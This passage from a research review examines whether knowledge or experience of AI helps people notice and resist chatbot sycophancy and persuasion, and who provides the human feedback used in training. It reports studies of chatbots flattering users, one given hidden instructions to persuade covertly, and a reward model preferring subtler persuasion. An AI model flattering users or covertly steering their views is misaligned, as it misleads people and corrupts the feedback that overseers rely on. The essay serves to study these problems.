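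General awareness of sycophancy seems to have helped little. When the interviewers raised the subject, 12 students said that chatbots they used in daily life gave inconsistent answers to agree with them. Four of those 12 had spotted the agreeing chatbot in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. The student who blamed uninformed questions, and who had missed the difference entirely, said that a chatbot's agreement "makes me take things with a grain of salt".

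Bo and colleagues also checked whether a student's background predicted noticing, so their study comes closest to testing premise 1 directly. They measured knowledge with a five-question quiz on machine learning, scored on both accuracy and confidence, and experience by asking students how often they used chatbots. Neither measure predicted who noticed.

Only seven students noticed, however, so the analysis had little chance of finding an effect. Its estimate is so imprecise that, for a student with a perfect quiz score, frequent chatbot use could multiply the odds of noticing by more than 100 or reduce them almost to zero. The students were also much alike. They were all between 20 and 23 and attended the same university, and 21 used chatbots at least once a week. The quiz covered topics such as overfitting and cross-validation, which a person can understand without knowing that chatbots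 tend to agree with their users.

Frequent use did seem to reduce the damage to students' beliefs about the programs. The researchers scored those beliefs from −100 (confidently wrong) to 100 (confidently right). The agreeing chatbot left less frequent users about 22 points lower than the correcting one did, but frequent users only about 4 points lower. The evidence for this gap is weaker than the paper suggests. The estimate is about twice its standard error, which gives a p-value of roughly .04, not the reported p < .02. The statistical model also had no separate term for frequent use. If frequent users ended up with more accurate beliefs whichever chatbot they had, the estimate could reflect that general advantage rather than protection against sycophancy.

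If the gap is real, experience may help even people who notice nothing unusual. Two students who had not spotted the agreeing chatbot said they always ask chatbots for alternatives or the downsides of their ideas. That habit could limit the harm from flattery even when users don't recognise the flattery.

The experiment cannot show that students could detect sycophancy, because no student tried two identical chatbots. Some people will name a difference if an interviewer asks for one, and the experiment did not measure how many, so some of the seven may not have detected sycophancy. On the other hand, students spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and more of them might have noticed over weeks of use, though by then it could be too late. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who were drawn into delusions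 during long exchanges with chatbots and kept spiralling even after they began to suspect that the chatbot was being sycophantic.

### Why agreement can pass for fairness

People asked to judge a chatbot may not recognise flattery, depending on what they are asked. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Although both kinds of chatbot were slanted, participants judged the ones that agreed with them to be unbiased and the ones that disagreed to be highly biased.

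By contrast, Rehani and colleagues asked people about uncritical agreement and eagerness to please, and participants' ratings of flattering and challenging chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. The two findings are compatible because people can notice that a chatbot is agreeing with them without regarding agreement as a bias, especially when they think they are right. Asking only about bias may therefore underestimate what people notice, and asking about eagerness to please may prompt them to notice something they would otherwise have missed.

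Subject knowledge should help most when a chatbot says something false, and may help less when it flatters users through its choice of true statements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Those who saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's effect was indistinguishable from that of a chatbot the researchers had told to supply confirming evidence, which can all be correct and still make someone more confident in a wrong idea.

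A person has to think of what the chatbot left out to notice that kind of flattery. A doctor reading a reassuring answer about chest pain might see that it never mentions the heart. Someone who understands how language models work but knows no medicine might suspect that the answer is too agreeable, but wouldn't know what was missing.

Familiarity with chatbots may also make flattery harder to notice, because ordinary chatbots already lean towards agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured how often GPT-5.4-mini sided with users' stated opinions on questions where 50% would be neutral. The model did so 71.7% of the time by default and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first. Heavy users probably get their idea of a normal reply from models like the default one, so they may be quick to spot a chatbot that flatters more than usual but slow to notice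 the usual amount.

### Evidence from related skills

Familiarity with language models does seem to improve a different skill, recognising text that they wrote. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to read English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or a language model had written each one. Annotators who seldom used such models did little better than chance. The majority vote of five annotators who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article in 300. Some of the articles were written by people, so the five could not have scored this well by labelling everything as AI-generated.

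The frequent users relied partly on words that language models favour and on qualities such as formality and a lack of originality. The same skill would probably help them notice stock compliments. But knowing that a chatbot wrote some praise doesn't show whether the user deserved it. The five users may also have been unusually careful readers before they used a chatbot, in which case more use would not give other people the same skill.

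*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied manipulation more directly by showing 34 people manipulative chatbot replies alongside neutral ones. People often recognised the manipulation from cues such as exaggerated agreement or slanted framing, but sometimes they took it for ordinary help. Noticing a cue and judging it improper are therefore separate steps, and experience could affect each differently. A regular user, for example, may spot exaggerated agreement at once but dismiss it as the way chatbots talk. A sample of 34 is too small to show how much knowledge affects either step.

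People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI may also be overconfident. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their own scores by about four. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately.

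Participants rated their own AI literacy, so the result has two possible explanations. Learning about AI may make people overconfident about what they can do with it, or confident people may overrate both their literacy and their performance. A right-or-wrong test of AI knowledge would help to tell these apart. The study examined how people judged their own performance, not a chatbot's sincerity, so it doesn't show that literate users miss more flattery. It does give researchers and companies a reason not to identify good judges by asking people how much they know.

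### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares how well people with different scores on AI literacy tests can tell flattering replies from fair ones. Naveed and Fain did ask participants about their experience with chatbots, but their main results don't break down the ratings by experience. They also asked about respect, trust and satisfaction, not flattery.

A direct test would include people ranging from those who have never used a chatbot to those who build them. Everyone would take a factual quiz on how developers train chatbots, why chatbots tend to agree with users and how a prompt's wording affects the answer. Researchers would separately record self-rated AI literacy, subject knowledge and chatbot use, measuring use from logs where participants allowed it. Otherwise, a result for "experienced users" could reflect knowledge, practice or confidence.

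Participants would then read both flattering and fair replies. The fair ones would need to include warm replies and deserved praise, or people could get a perfect score by flagging every compliment. The flattering ones would need to include replies that slant the framing or leave out objections, as well as open praise. Some participants would discuss their own problems, since people may judge praise differently when it is addressed to them. Researchers would first ask what people thought of each reply without mentioning flattery, then ask them to flag the flattering ones. The difference between the two answers would show how much flattery people can detect when asked to look for it but normally overlook.

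The study would have to be much larger than the debugging experiment. If the correlation between tested literacy and discernment were 0.2, researchers would need about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 24 people, the correlation would have to be about 0.55 for the same chance. Each person's discernment score would be imprecise however many people took part. The novice in the earlier invented example had a d′ of 0.76. If that figure came from 20 flattering and 20 fair replies, its standard error would be nearly 0.5.

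If literate participants flagged more replies of both kinds, with no gain in d′, they would only be more suspicious. If they did better only on open praise, they would probably know little beyond the stock phrases. If they did better only after someone told them to look for flattery, their knowledge might seldom affect the feedback companies collect, because users get no such reminder before they click thumbs-up.

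## Whether noticing or being taught protects people

An influential theory in consumer research gives a reason to expect that recognising flattery helps people resist it, though flattery could still sway someone who recognises every instance. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn to cope with advertising and sales pitches. Persuasion knowledge is what a person knows about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to respond to them. For example, a shopper who hears that an offer ends tonight may recognise the tactic, ignore the deadline and think a little less of the shop.

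The shopper also has goals of her own, so she may recognise a sales pitch without rejecting it. She may want the coat anyway, or learn something useful from the pitch. Orchinik and Rand use the theory to predict that recognition leads to resistance, but the theory itself is broader than that prediction.

Flattery may be a hard case for that prediction. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh's review, *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (2015), identified three motives for resisting: a threat to one's freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about deception. Only the last could make the man in the birthday example resist, and a reply that agrees with him gives him little reason to suspect deception. In two experiments, Nordmo and Selart (*The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, 2015) found that negative persuasion made people more sceptical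 than positive persuasion did, and more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. The experiments didn't test compliments from chatbots, but if the pattern carries over, flattery should arouse less suspicion than most persuasion.

### Persuasion that people recognise

People can recognise persuasion and still change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 registered voters used a chatbot service built for the study. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. A second group used the service without those instructions for eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.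 A control group received neither kind of persuasion.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated a question about monthly payments of $1,500 as a yes-or-no vote, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. People had little trouble recognising the open attempt, rating that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on how much it tried to persuade them than the control group rated one that chatted about autumn. For hidden persuasion, the difference from the control group was 0.13.

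This doesn't mean that hiding persuasion makes it weaker, because the two groups received very different amounts of it. The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once per conversation, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the sentences naming it ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the time their effect was measured. Adjusting for people who never received a hidden argument raises the estimated effect of hidden persuasion to 0.068, still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

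An earlier pilot on the same service shows that hidden persuasion can work when the topic does come up. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and some of that difference remained three weeks later.

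The experiment shows that the effect remained large even though many people recognised the open attempt. It cannot show whether they would have moved further if they hadn't recognised it. The comparison is between group averages, so the people who noticed most may have moved least. People also rated the chatbot after the conversation, so some may have recognised its purpose too late to argue back.

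The chatbot's hidden instructions to persuade also made people slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations on each question, although they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues then took 437 messages that had led the chatbot to mention basic income and generated an openly persuasive reply to each. A publicly available reward model scored the subtler reply higher in 67% of all pairs, and in 80% of those where the open reply mentioned basic income. Training on such scores could therefore make a model's persuasion less conspicuous without stopping it.

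Fogg and Nass's 1997 experiment tested more directly whether knowing about flattery protects people. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes how the experimenters repeatedly told some players of a guessing game that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how they were playing, so the players didn't have to detect the flattery themselves. These players still rated their performance higher than players who got generic feedback. The stakes were low, though, and people might try harder to discount praise before making a decision that mattered to them.

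Knowing that a machine wrote a message doesn't seem to help much either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labelling a message as written by an AI or a human expert made no difference to how persuasive it was, although most participants believed the labels. Such a label identifies the author but not the author's purpose, which is what persuasion knowledge is about.

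### What warnings change

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting view, or in a randomly chosen direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

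The warning reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and type of warning before averaging, because the AI moved people much further on some topics than on others. Averaging the shifts in points gives a smaller reduction of about a quarter. People without the warning shifted by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that shift by an average of 2.1 points.

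In the second experiment, some participants also read which way the AI would argue, but this made no detectable difference. If the warning had worked by helping people pick out slanted arguments, knowing the direction of the slant should have helped them further. The result fits better with a general increase in caution, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest extra benefit.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' attitudes moved towards it. Most of them were unaware of the bias or its influence on them. Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the effect.

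One possible explanation is that a warned person can argue with a chatbot that is making a case, but has nobody to argue with when the words appear in their own essay. People who only read the same suggestions as ordinary text were influenced less than people who wrote with them, so some of the influence came from working the slanted views into their own writing. Flattery resembles autocomplete in this way, since the man in the birthday example gave the excuse that he was tired and the chatbot finished the thought for him. That may be why, in one study, warning labels on sycophantic AI changed how people perceived it but not how much it influenced them.

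Warnings can also work by directing attention without adding knowledge. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments in which people made medical decisions with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. In one, everyone learned how often the AI made mistakes, but some saw the figure stated as its accuracy and others as its risk of error. Those who read about the risk of error followed fewer wrong suggestions. Since both versions contain the same fact, the advantage must have come from what people were thinking about. Likewise, experienced users who know that chatbots flatter people may benefit little from that knowledge unless something reminds them of it.

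### Discernment or suspicion

A warning that makes people resist manipulation could also make them resist good advice. Every AI in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments could not measure how the warning would affect people's responses to a balanced AI. Testing the novice in the earlier invented example only on flattering replies would have the same problem, because a rise in general suspicion would look like an improvement.

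Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a change small enough to be due to chance. This is reassuring, but people can dismiss the next thing a chatbot tells them without changing their general opinion of AI.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how suspicion of an AI can make people less open to correction. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on some question, for example by believing that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change each participant's mind.

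The strongest warning reduced by 28% how much the chatbot corrected people's beliefs. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants gave up the misconception altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest one. Those who saw it wrote more and argued more, but the chatbot they were arguing against was trying to correct them. General trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly.

This warning appealed to party loyalty, whereas Orchinik and Rand's described how language models can behave, so theirs may not make people less accurate in the same way. But the result shows that people can become harder to persuade and also less accurate.

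Whether general suspicion helps people depends on how often chatbots mislead them. Suppose someone has ten conversations with chatbots. Eight move her beliefs 5 points closer to the truth and two move them 5 points further away, so she ends up 30 points closer overall. A warning that halved every shift would leave her only 15 points closer, even though it halved the damage from the two misleading conversations. If eight of the ten had been misleading, she would have ended up 30 points further away, and the same warning would have reduced that to 15. General suspicion is therefore a reasonable defence against a chatbot that usually misleads, but it does more harm than good when the chatbot is usually right and occasionally flatters.

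### Lessons in how chatbots work

A longer lesson might work better than a warning at helping people tell good replies from bad ones. Fan and colleagues built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and pick whichever of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. The examples also show how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

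The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to the tutorial or a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without giving a cause, and the third recommended hotels while promoting certain "featured" ones. Participants knew that no real money would change hands.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58). If half of the people who watched the video had been persuaded, about 37% of those who took the tutorial would have been. The 95% confidence interval is 0.35 to 0.96, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

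The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who gave in to the chatbots, so they don't explain the tutorial's benefit. People may be poor judges of what they have learned, and a factual test might have predicted who gave in. Or the tutorial may have acted as a long warning, since it included examples of manipulation and the history video was not designed to. Reduced trust in AI can't explain the benefit, because trust fell by about the same amount in both groups.

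Persuasion became less successful in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance that doesn't distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation, but they also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity than those who hadn't ($71.81, compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18, compared with $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so they compare different kinds of people, and the sums were imaginary.

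The other sign of discernment is that people who had taken the tutorial rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and more socially responsible. The researchers found this encouraging because they had classified the chatbot's recommendations as ethical persuasion. That label is doubtful because, by their own analysis, the chatbot's most common tactics were biased information and claims of scarcity. Some people may have rated it as more truthful because they failed to recognise how it was steering them.

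Training can also protect people by changing what a chatbot says to them. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied 60 people with little experience of chatbots. In two scenarios before training and two afterwards, each person ranked items by their value for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. Everyone watched a video explaining AI sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

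People who began with worse rankings got worse advice. Each additional wrong item in someone's first ranking was associated with about a quarter of an additional wrong item in GPT-4o's recommendations. The more of a person's mistakes the chatbot repeated, the worse that person's final ranking tended to be. Some of this pattern could reflect difficulty, since a hard scenario might lead both the person and the chatbot to make mistakes, and the analysis of advice quality, as described, didn't adjust for the scenario. If the rest of the pattern is real, less knowledgeable people have a disadvantage unrelated to noticing, because they give the chatbot more mistakes to repeat.

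The training against sycophancy made GPT-4o much less likely to place a wrong item at exactly the rank the user had given it (odds ratio 0.26 relative to general prompt training). It did not detectably reduce how often wrong items appeared anywhere in the advice. If a user had wrongly ranked a mirror second, the chatbot might still list it, but fifth. Neither kind of training improved people's final rankings.

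With only 60 participants, these results are uncertain. The figures are compatible with the training having halved the odds of repeated errors or more than doubled them. By one measure, the chatbot was already following the trained group's wrong rankings more closely than the other group's before training began, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal. Because both groups watched the video about sycophancy, the experiment measures only the effect of the extra lessons.

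Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o repeated users' errors partly because words already in a conversation become more likely to appear again. Better prompting can reduce this effect only if the user leaves the mistaken idea out, which is difficult without knowing it is mistaken. For example, a person who asks "Is there anything wrong with my list?" invites criticism but also puts the whole list, including any mistakes, into the conversation.

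### Whether familiarity protects people

A lesson can help people even if ordinary experience with chatbots doesn't. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, neither prior experience with AI nor expertise in it significantly predicted who would be persuaded. The odds ratio for each extra point of experience was 0.98, close to no effect, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.25. But the uncertainty is greater for larger differences in experience. For two people three points apart, the interval would run from about 0.46 to 1.95, so experience could still be a considerable advantage or disadvantage.

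Studies have had mixed results on whether knowledge or experience of AI protects people from its influence. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that discussing a policy with a language model moved voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, and that familiarity with such models made no significant difference. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that a biased model influenced people who knew more about AI somewhat less, but the correlation was weak. In the experiment on basic income, hidden persuasion had a larger effect on the heaviest users of the service, though most of the differences between subgroups could have been chance. In Bo and colleagues' small debugging experiment, by contrast, there were signs that the AI's agreement did less damage to frequent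 users' beliefs.

Experience may change how people explain their decisions more than how they make them. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings to see whether this would affect valuations. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience relied on those prices as much as students did. The students admitted it, whereas most of the agents said they had used their professional judgement. An experienced chatbot user who says that flattery doesn't affect her could be making the same mistake.

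Cheng and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on flattery itself. The final version, published in *Science*, covers 2,405 people. Participants got a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they, or a person they imagined being, had done in a conflict. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table gives the average difference in ratings between those who got the endorsing reply and those who got the disapproving one.

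| What participants did | Number of people | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply about an imagined conflict, in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Read a reply about an imagined conflict, described as coming from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

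The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the other person and had already formed a view. Even so, people who were flattered in the live chat felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than people who were criticised. Some of each difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery, because no group received neutral replies. The researchers considered including one, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

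Being sceptical of the source did not detectably protect people. When participants believed an AI had written a reply, they trusted it less and thought it was worse, but the reply affected their judgement of the conflict about as much as when they believed a person had written it. A friendly tone made no significant difference to those judgements either, so making chatbots sound colder would probably not solve the problem.

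Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the effects depended on people's demographics, personality, attitudes to AI or familiarity with it. Accounting for these traits barely changed the results, with two exceptions. Replies that endorsed the user's conduct had more effect on people with positive attitudes to AI in the first experiment, and on people who considered the source objective in the second. People judged the source after reading its reply, so some may have called it objective because they had already accepted what it said.

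These exceptions suggest that what people believe about chatbots may matter more than how often they use them. A daily user who admires a chatbot could be more at risk than an occasional user who sees it as a machine for producing plausible text. Teaching people that chatbots aren't objective might therefore help where experience doesn't. The experiment didn't test such teaching, and participants weren't asked whether they had noticed the flattery.

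### Why a similar effect does not mean equal risk

Cheng and colleagues' finding is strong evidence that familiarity doesn't make people immune. In the live chat, the endorsing replies raised participants' sense of being in the right by about one point on average. If the more familiar half had been immune, the other half would have had to move about two points to produce that average. That two-point gap would be about nine times its standard error, so the researchers would almost certainly have detected it.

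Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. An average effect is estimated from the whole sample, but a gap between two halves is the difference between two less precise estimates, so its standard error is about twice as large. For willingness to repair the relationship, the two halves would have needed to differ by about 0.76 points, more than the average effect of 0.49, for an 80% chance of detection. So the flattery could have reduced willingness by 0.87 points in one half and 0.11 in the other, and the experiment would still have had a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

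An effect specific to a small minority would be even harder to detect. If 5% of the 800 participants had some trait that made them vulnerable, that would be 40 people, split between the two kinds of chatbot. The effect on them would have to differ from the effect on everyone else by about 1.7 points on the seven-point scale to have the same chance of being detected. Correcting for the number of traits tested, as the researchers did, raises the required difference further.

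An experiment also cannot detect the effect of a trait that hardly anyone in it has. The participants lived in the United States, were fluent in English and had an average age of 38. Cheng and colleagues explain in the preprint that they asked people to recall fairly minor conflicts for the live chat, to avoid causing distress, so few were likely to be discussing a violent partner or a belief that their relatives were poisoning them. The results can show that ordinary adults respond to flattery in similar ways during ordinary quarrels, but not how someone in the middle of a psychotic episode would respond.

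A single chat of eight rounds also cannot capture the effects of repetition. Someone who asks about a quarrel once might respond to any one reply the same way as someone who asks about it every night, and the experiment would measure the same effect on both.

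## Whose judgements reach model training and release decisions

Premise 2 of the four-premise argument is that the people whose judgements reach training know AI better than most users do. Their judgements reach training through at least seven channels.

| Channel | What they judge | Whose conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Two or more answers to the same request | A stranger's or their own, depending on the project |
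| Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One answer or a whole conversation | Their own |
| Users in A/B tests | The version of the chatbot they happen to get | Their own |
| Voters on public comparison sites | Two answers from unnamed models | Their own |
| Expert testers | Replies to prompts they write to look for faults | Their own test conversations |
| Opt-in early testers | A model the company has not yet released | Their own |
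| AI judges | Answers, graded against written rules | Anyone's |

Most people in these channels never see a reply to someone unlike themselves. The main exceptions are annotators who work on strangers' requests.

### Paid annotators

The fullest descriptions of paid annotators date from 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about training their models up to August 2025. OpenAI described the 40 contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. About half lived in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States. Most of the answers they judged were to requests from OpenAI's customers rather than their own. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data.

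Anthropic's crowdworkers from the same year all lived in the United States. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. They held their own conversations with the model and chose which of two replies to continue from. Anthropic mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmless.

Both groups were well educated, but a degree doesn't show that someone knows how chatbots work, and the figures don't measure AI knowledge. OpenAI selected contractors partly by how closely their rankings matched its researchers' rankings. This screening can bring researchers' preferences into the data even if the annotators know little about AI.

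Chalkidis found no age or education figures for the annotators of any later model. Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not say how many people made them. Anthropic said only that it hires annotators through several data-work platforms. Google said it considers diversity of age, gender and ethnicity in "certain" projects but did not say whether those include preference ratings. Chalkidis found nothing about how Google chose annotators for its Gemma models or how Alibaba chose them for its Qwen models.

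Public research datasets give some idea of who does this kind of work, but not of whom the companies hire. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that PRISM contains the preferences of people born in 75 countries and living in 38. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A labelling company paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, and the researchers asked them to follow their own opinions, not a rubric.

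Crowdworkers can also give high scores to models they have reservations about. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chat with a language model and then answer an AI interviewer's questions about it. Most of the workers were white, aged 20 to 50 and university-educated, and 60% were men. They gave the models an average of 4.58 out of 5, but when another AI system graded their general comments from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), the average was 1.97, or mediocre. The study accepted only workers with a 99% approval rate on earlier tasks, and people who depend on such ratings may be reluctant to give low ones.

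Age seems to affect which models people prefer. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, each of whom held the same conversation with two unnamed models and compared them. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those aged 55 or over. A panel as young as OpenAI's 2022 contractors could therefore favour different models than a panel that resembled the public would, although the rankings don't show whether flattery affected these preferences.

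Petrova and colleagues found that 10% of comparisons ended in a tie when they asked for an overall winner, but 65% did when they asked about trust, ethics and safety. This may be because many of the conversations didn't raise such issues, or because people found these qualities hard to judge. Either way, someone can have a clear overall preference without seeing any difference in safety. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies and so has an interest in demand for representative panels.

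Which annotators a company keeps can matter as much as which ones it recruits. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people with no real opinion often make up an answer on the spot. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### Users who click, comment or keep using the chatbot

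The most detailed evidence on who gives feedback inside a chatbot comes from Cooper and Zafiroglu's May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. About 84% had given feedback through ChatGPT's own buttons or text box. Men made up 63.1% of the sample, and more than three-quarters of all respondents were aged 18 to 34. Before ChatGPT, 41.0% had used AI or data-science tools for more than basic exploration. Of all respondents, 26.5% had formal training in these subjects, and 21.3% worked or had worked in a related field.

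These figures partly reflect how the researchers recruited participants. They advertised on their own social media accounts and on technical forums such as GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face, where many AI developers gather. They then used Prolific to reach people with less connection to the field. They warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general or even those who give feedback. AI professionals probably made up a far larger share of the sample than of the public, but nearly four-fifths of participants had never worked in the field.

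Within the sample, daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People who had already used AI tools were more likely to have written a comment, by roughly 15 percentage points, judging from the strength of the reported association. Both links were weak, and Cooper and Zafiroglu report no significant link between AI background and clicking a thumb. Thumbs were the most common kind of feedback, used by 76.0% of respondents, while only 29.0% had written a comment. The evidence therefore suggests that the most common kind of feedback is linked to familiarity with ChatGPT rather than knowledge of AI.

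The comments were mostly about performance. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people who had written comments why they had most recently done so. The most common reason was contributing to AI development, followed by commenting on a particular use, reporting technical faults and suggesting features. Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed reasons. The researchers attribute this to the interface's focus on quick, individual reactions.

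That explanation is plausible, but the survey had no second interface to compare. OpenAI had publicly asked for reports of harmful outputs, and its comment box let users mark a problem as one of harm, honesty or helpfulness. People willing to write to a software company may care more about performance than others do. The wording of feedback requests could also attract such people, because a promise to "help improve the model" appeals mainly to someone who wants a better model. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which reports tests with eBay users and staff, found that feedback features often didn't clearly explain how the user would benefit.

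ChatGPT's users have changed since that survey, when only about 15% of American adults had tried it. By mid-2025, hundreds of millions of people were using such services every week, according to Caoui's *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025). Newer figures show how rarely people rate replies, but not who rates them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. They rated about 0.6% of its replies, and 2% of their conversations included a rating. These users were software developers, so technical skill alone evidently doesn't make people give feedback.

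When so few people leave ratings, small differences in how often they do so can give some groups much more influence than others. If 3% of experienced users' conversations ended in a rating and 1% of beginners' did, each experienced user would have three times the influence of a beginner who held as many conversations. A rating may also be weak evidence about any particular reply. In the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation.

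A company's A/B tests can include people who never click a feedback button, because it also measures how much people use the chatbot. If the company assigns users at random, the test group should resemble its customers, including inexperienced and vulnerable ones. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 release doesn't describe the test users' age, education or knowledge of AI.

Some people can have more influence than others even in a perfectly representative test group. Suppose 80 occasional users each send 5 messages a week and 20 frequent users each send 50. The frequent users are a fifth of the group but send 1,000 of its 1,400 messages, or 71%. They largely determine the result if the company averages over all messages, but count for only 20% of it if the company first calculates a figure for each person and then averages those figures.

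### Voters on public comparison sites

LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, lets anyone type a request and compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can choose either answer, call a tie or reject both. LMArena tells voters that their preferences have changed how developers train models and which ones they release. It has an interest in emphasising its influence, but developers do test models there before launch. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests.

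The public has no breakdown of LMArena's voters by age, education or AI knowledge. LMArena says it shares conversations and votes but no personal information, which protects voters' privacy but prevents outsiders from checking whom they represent. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) criticises this lack of information. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that people choose both to visit the site and to vote. Many voters are therefore probably interested in comparing chatbots.

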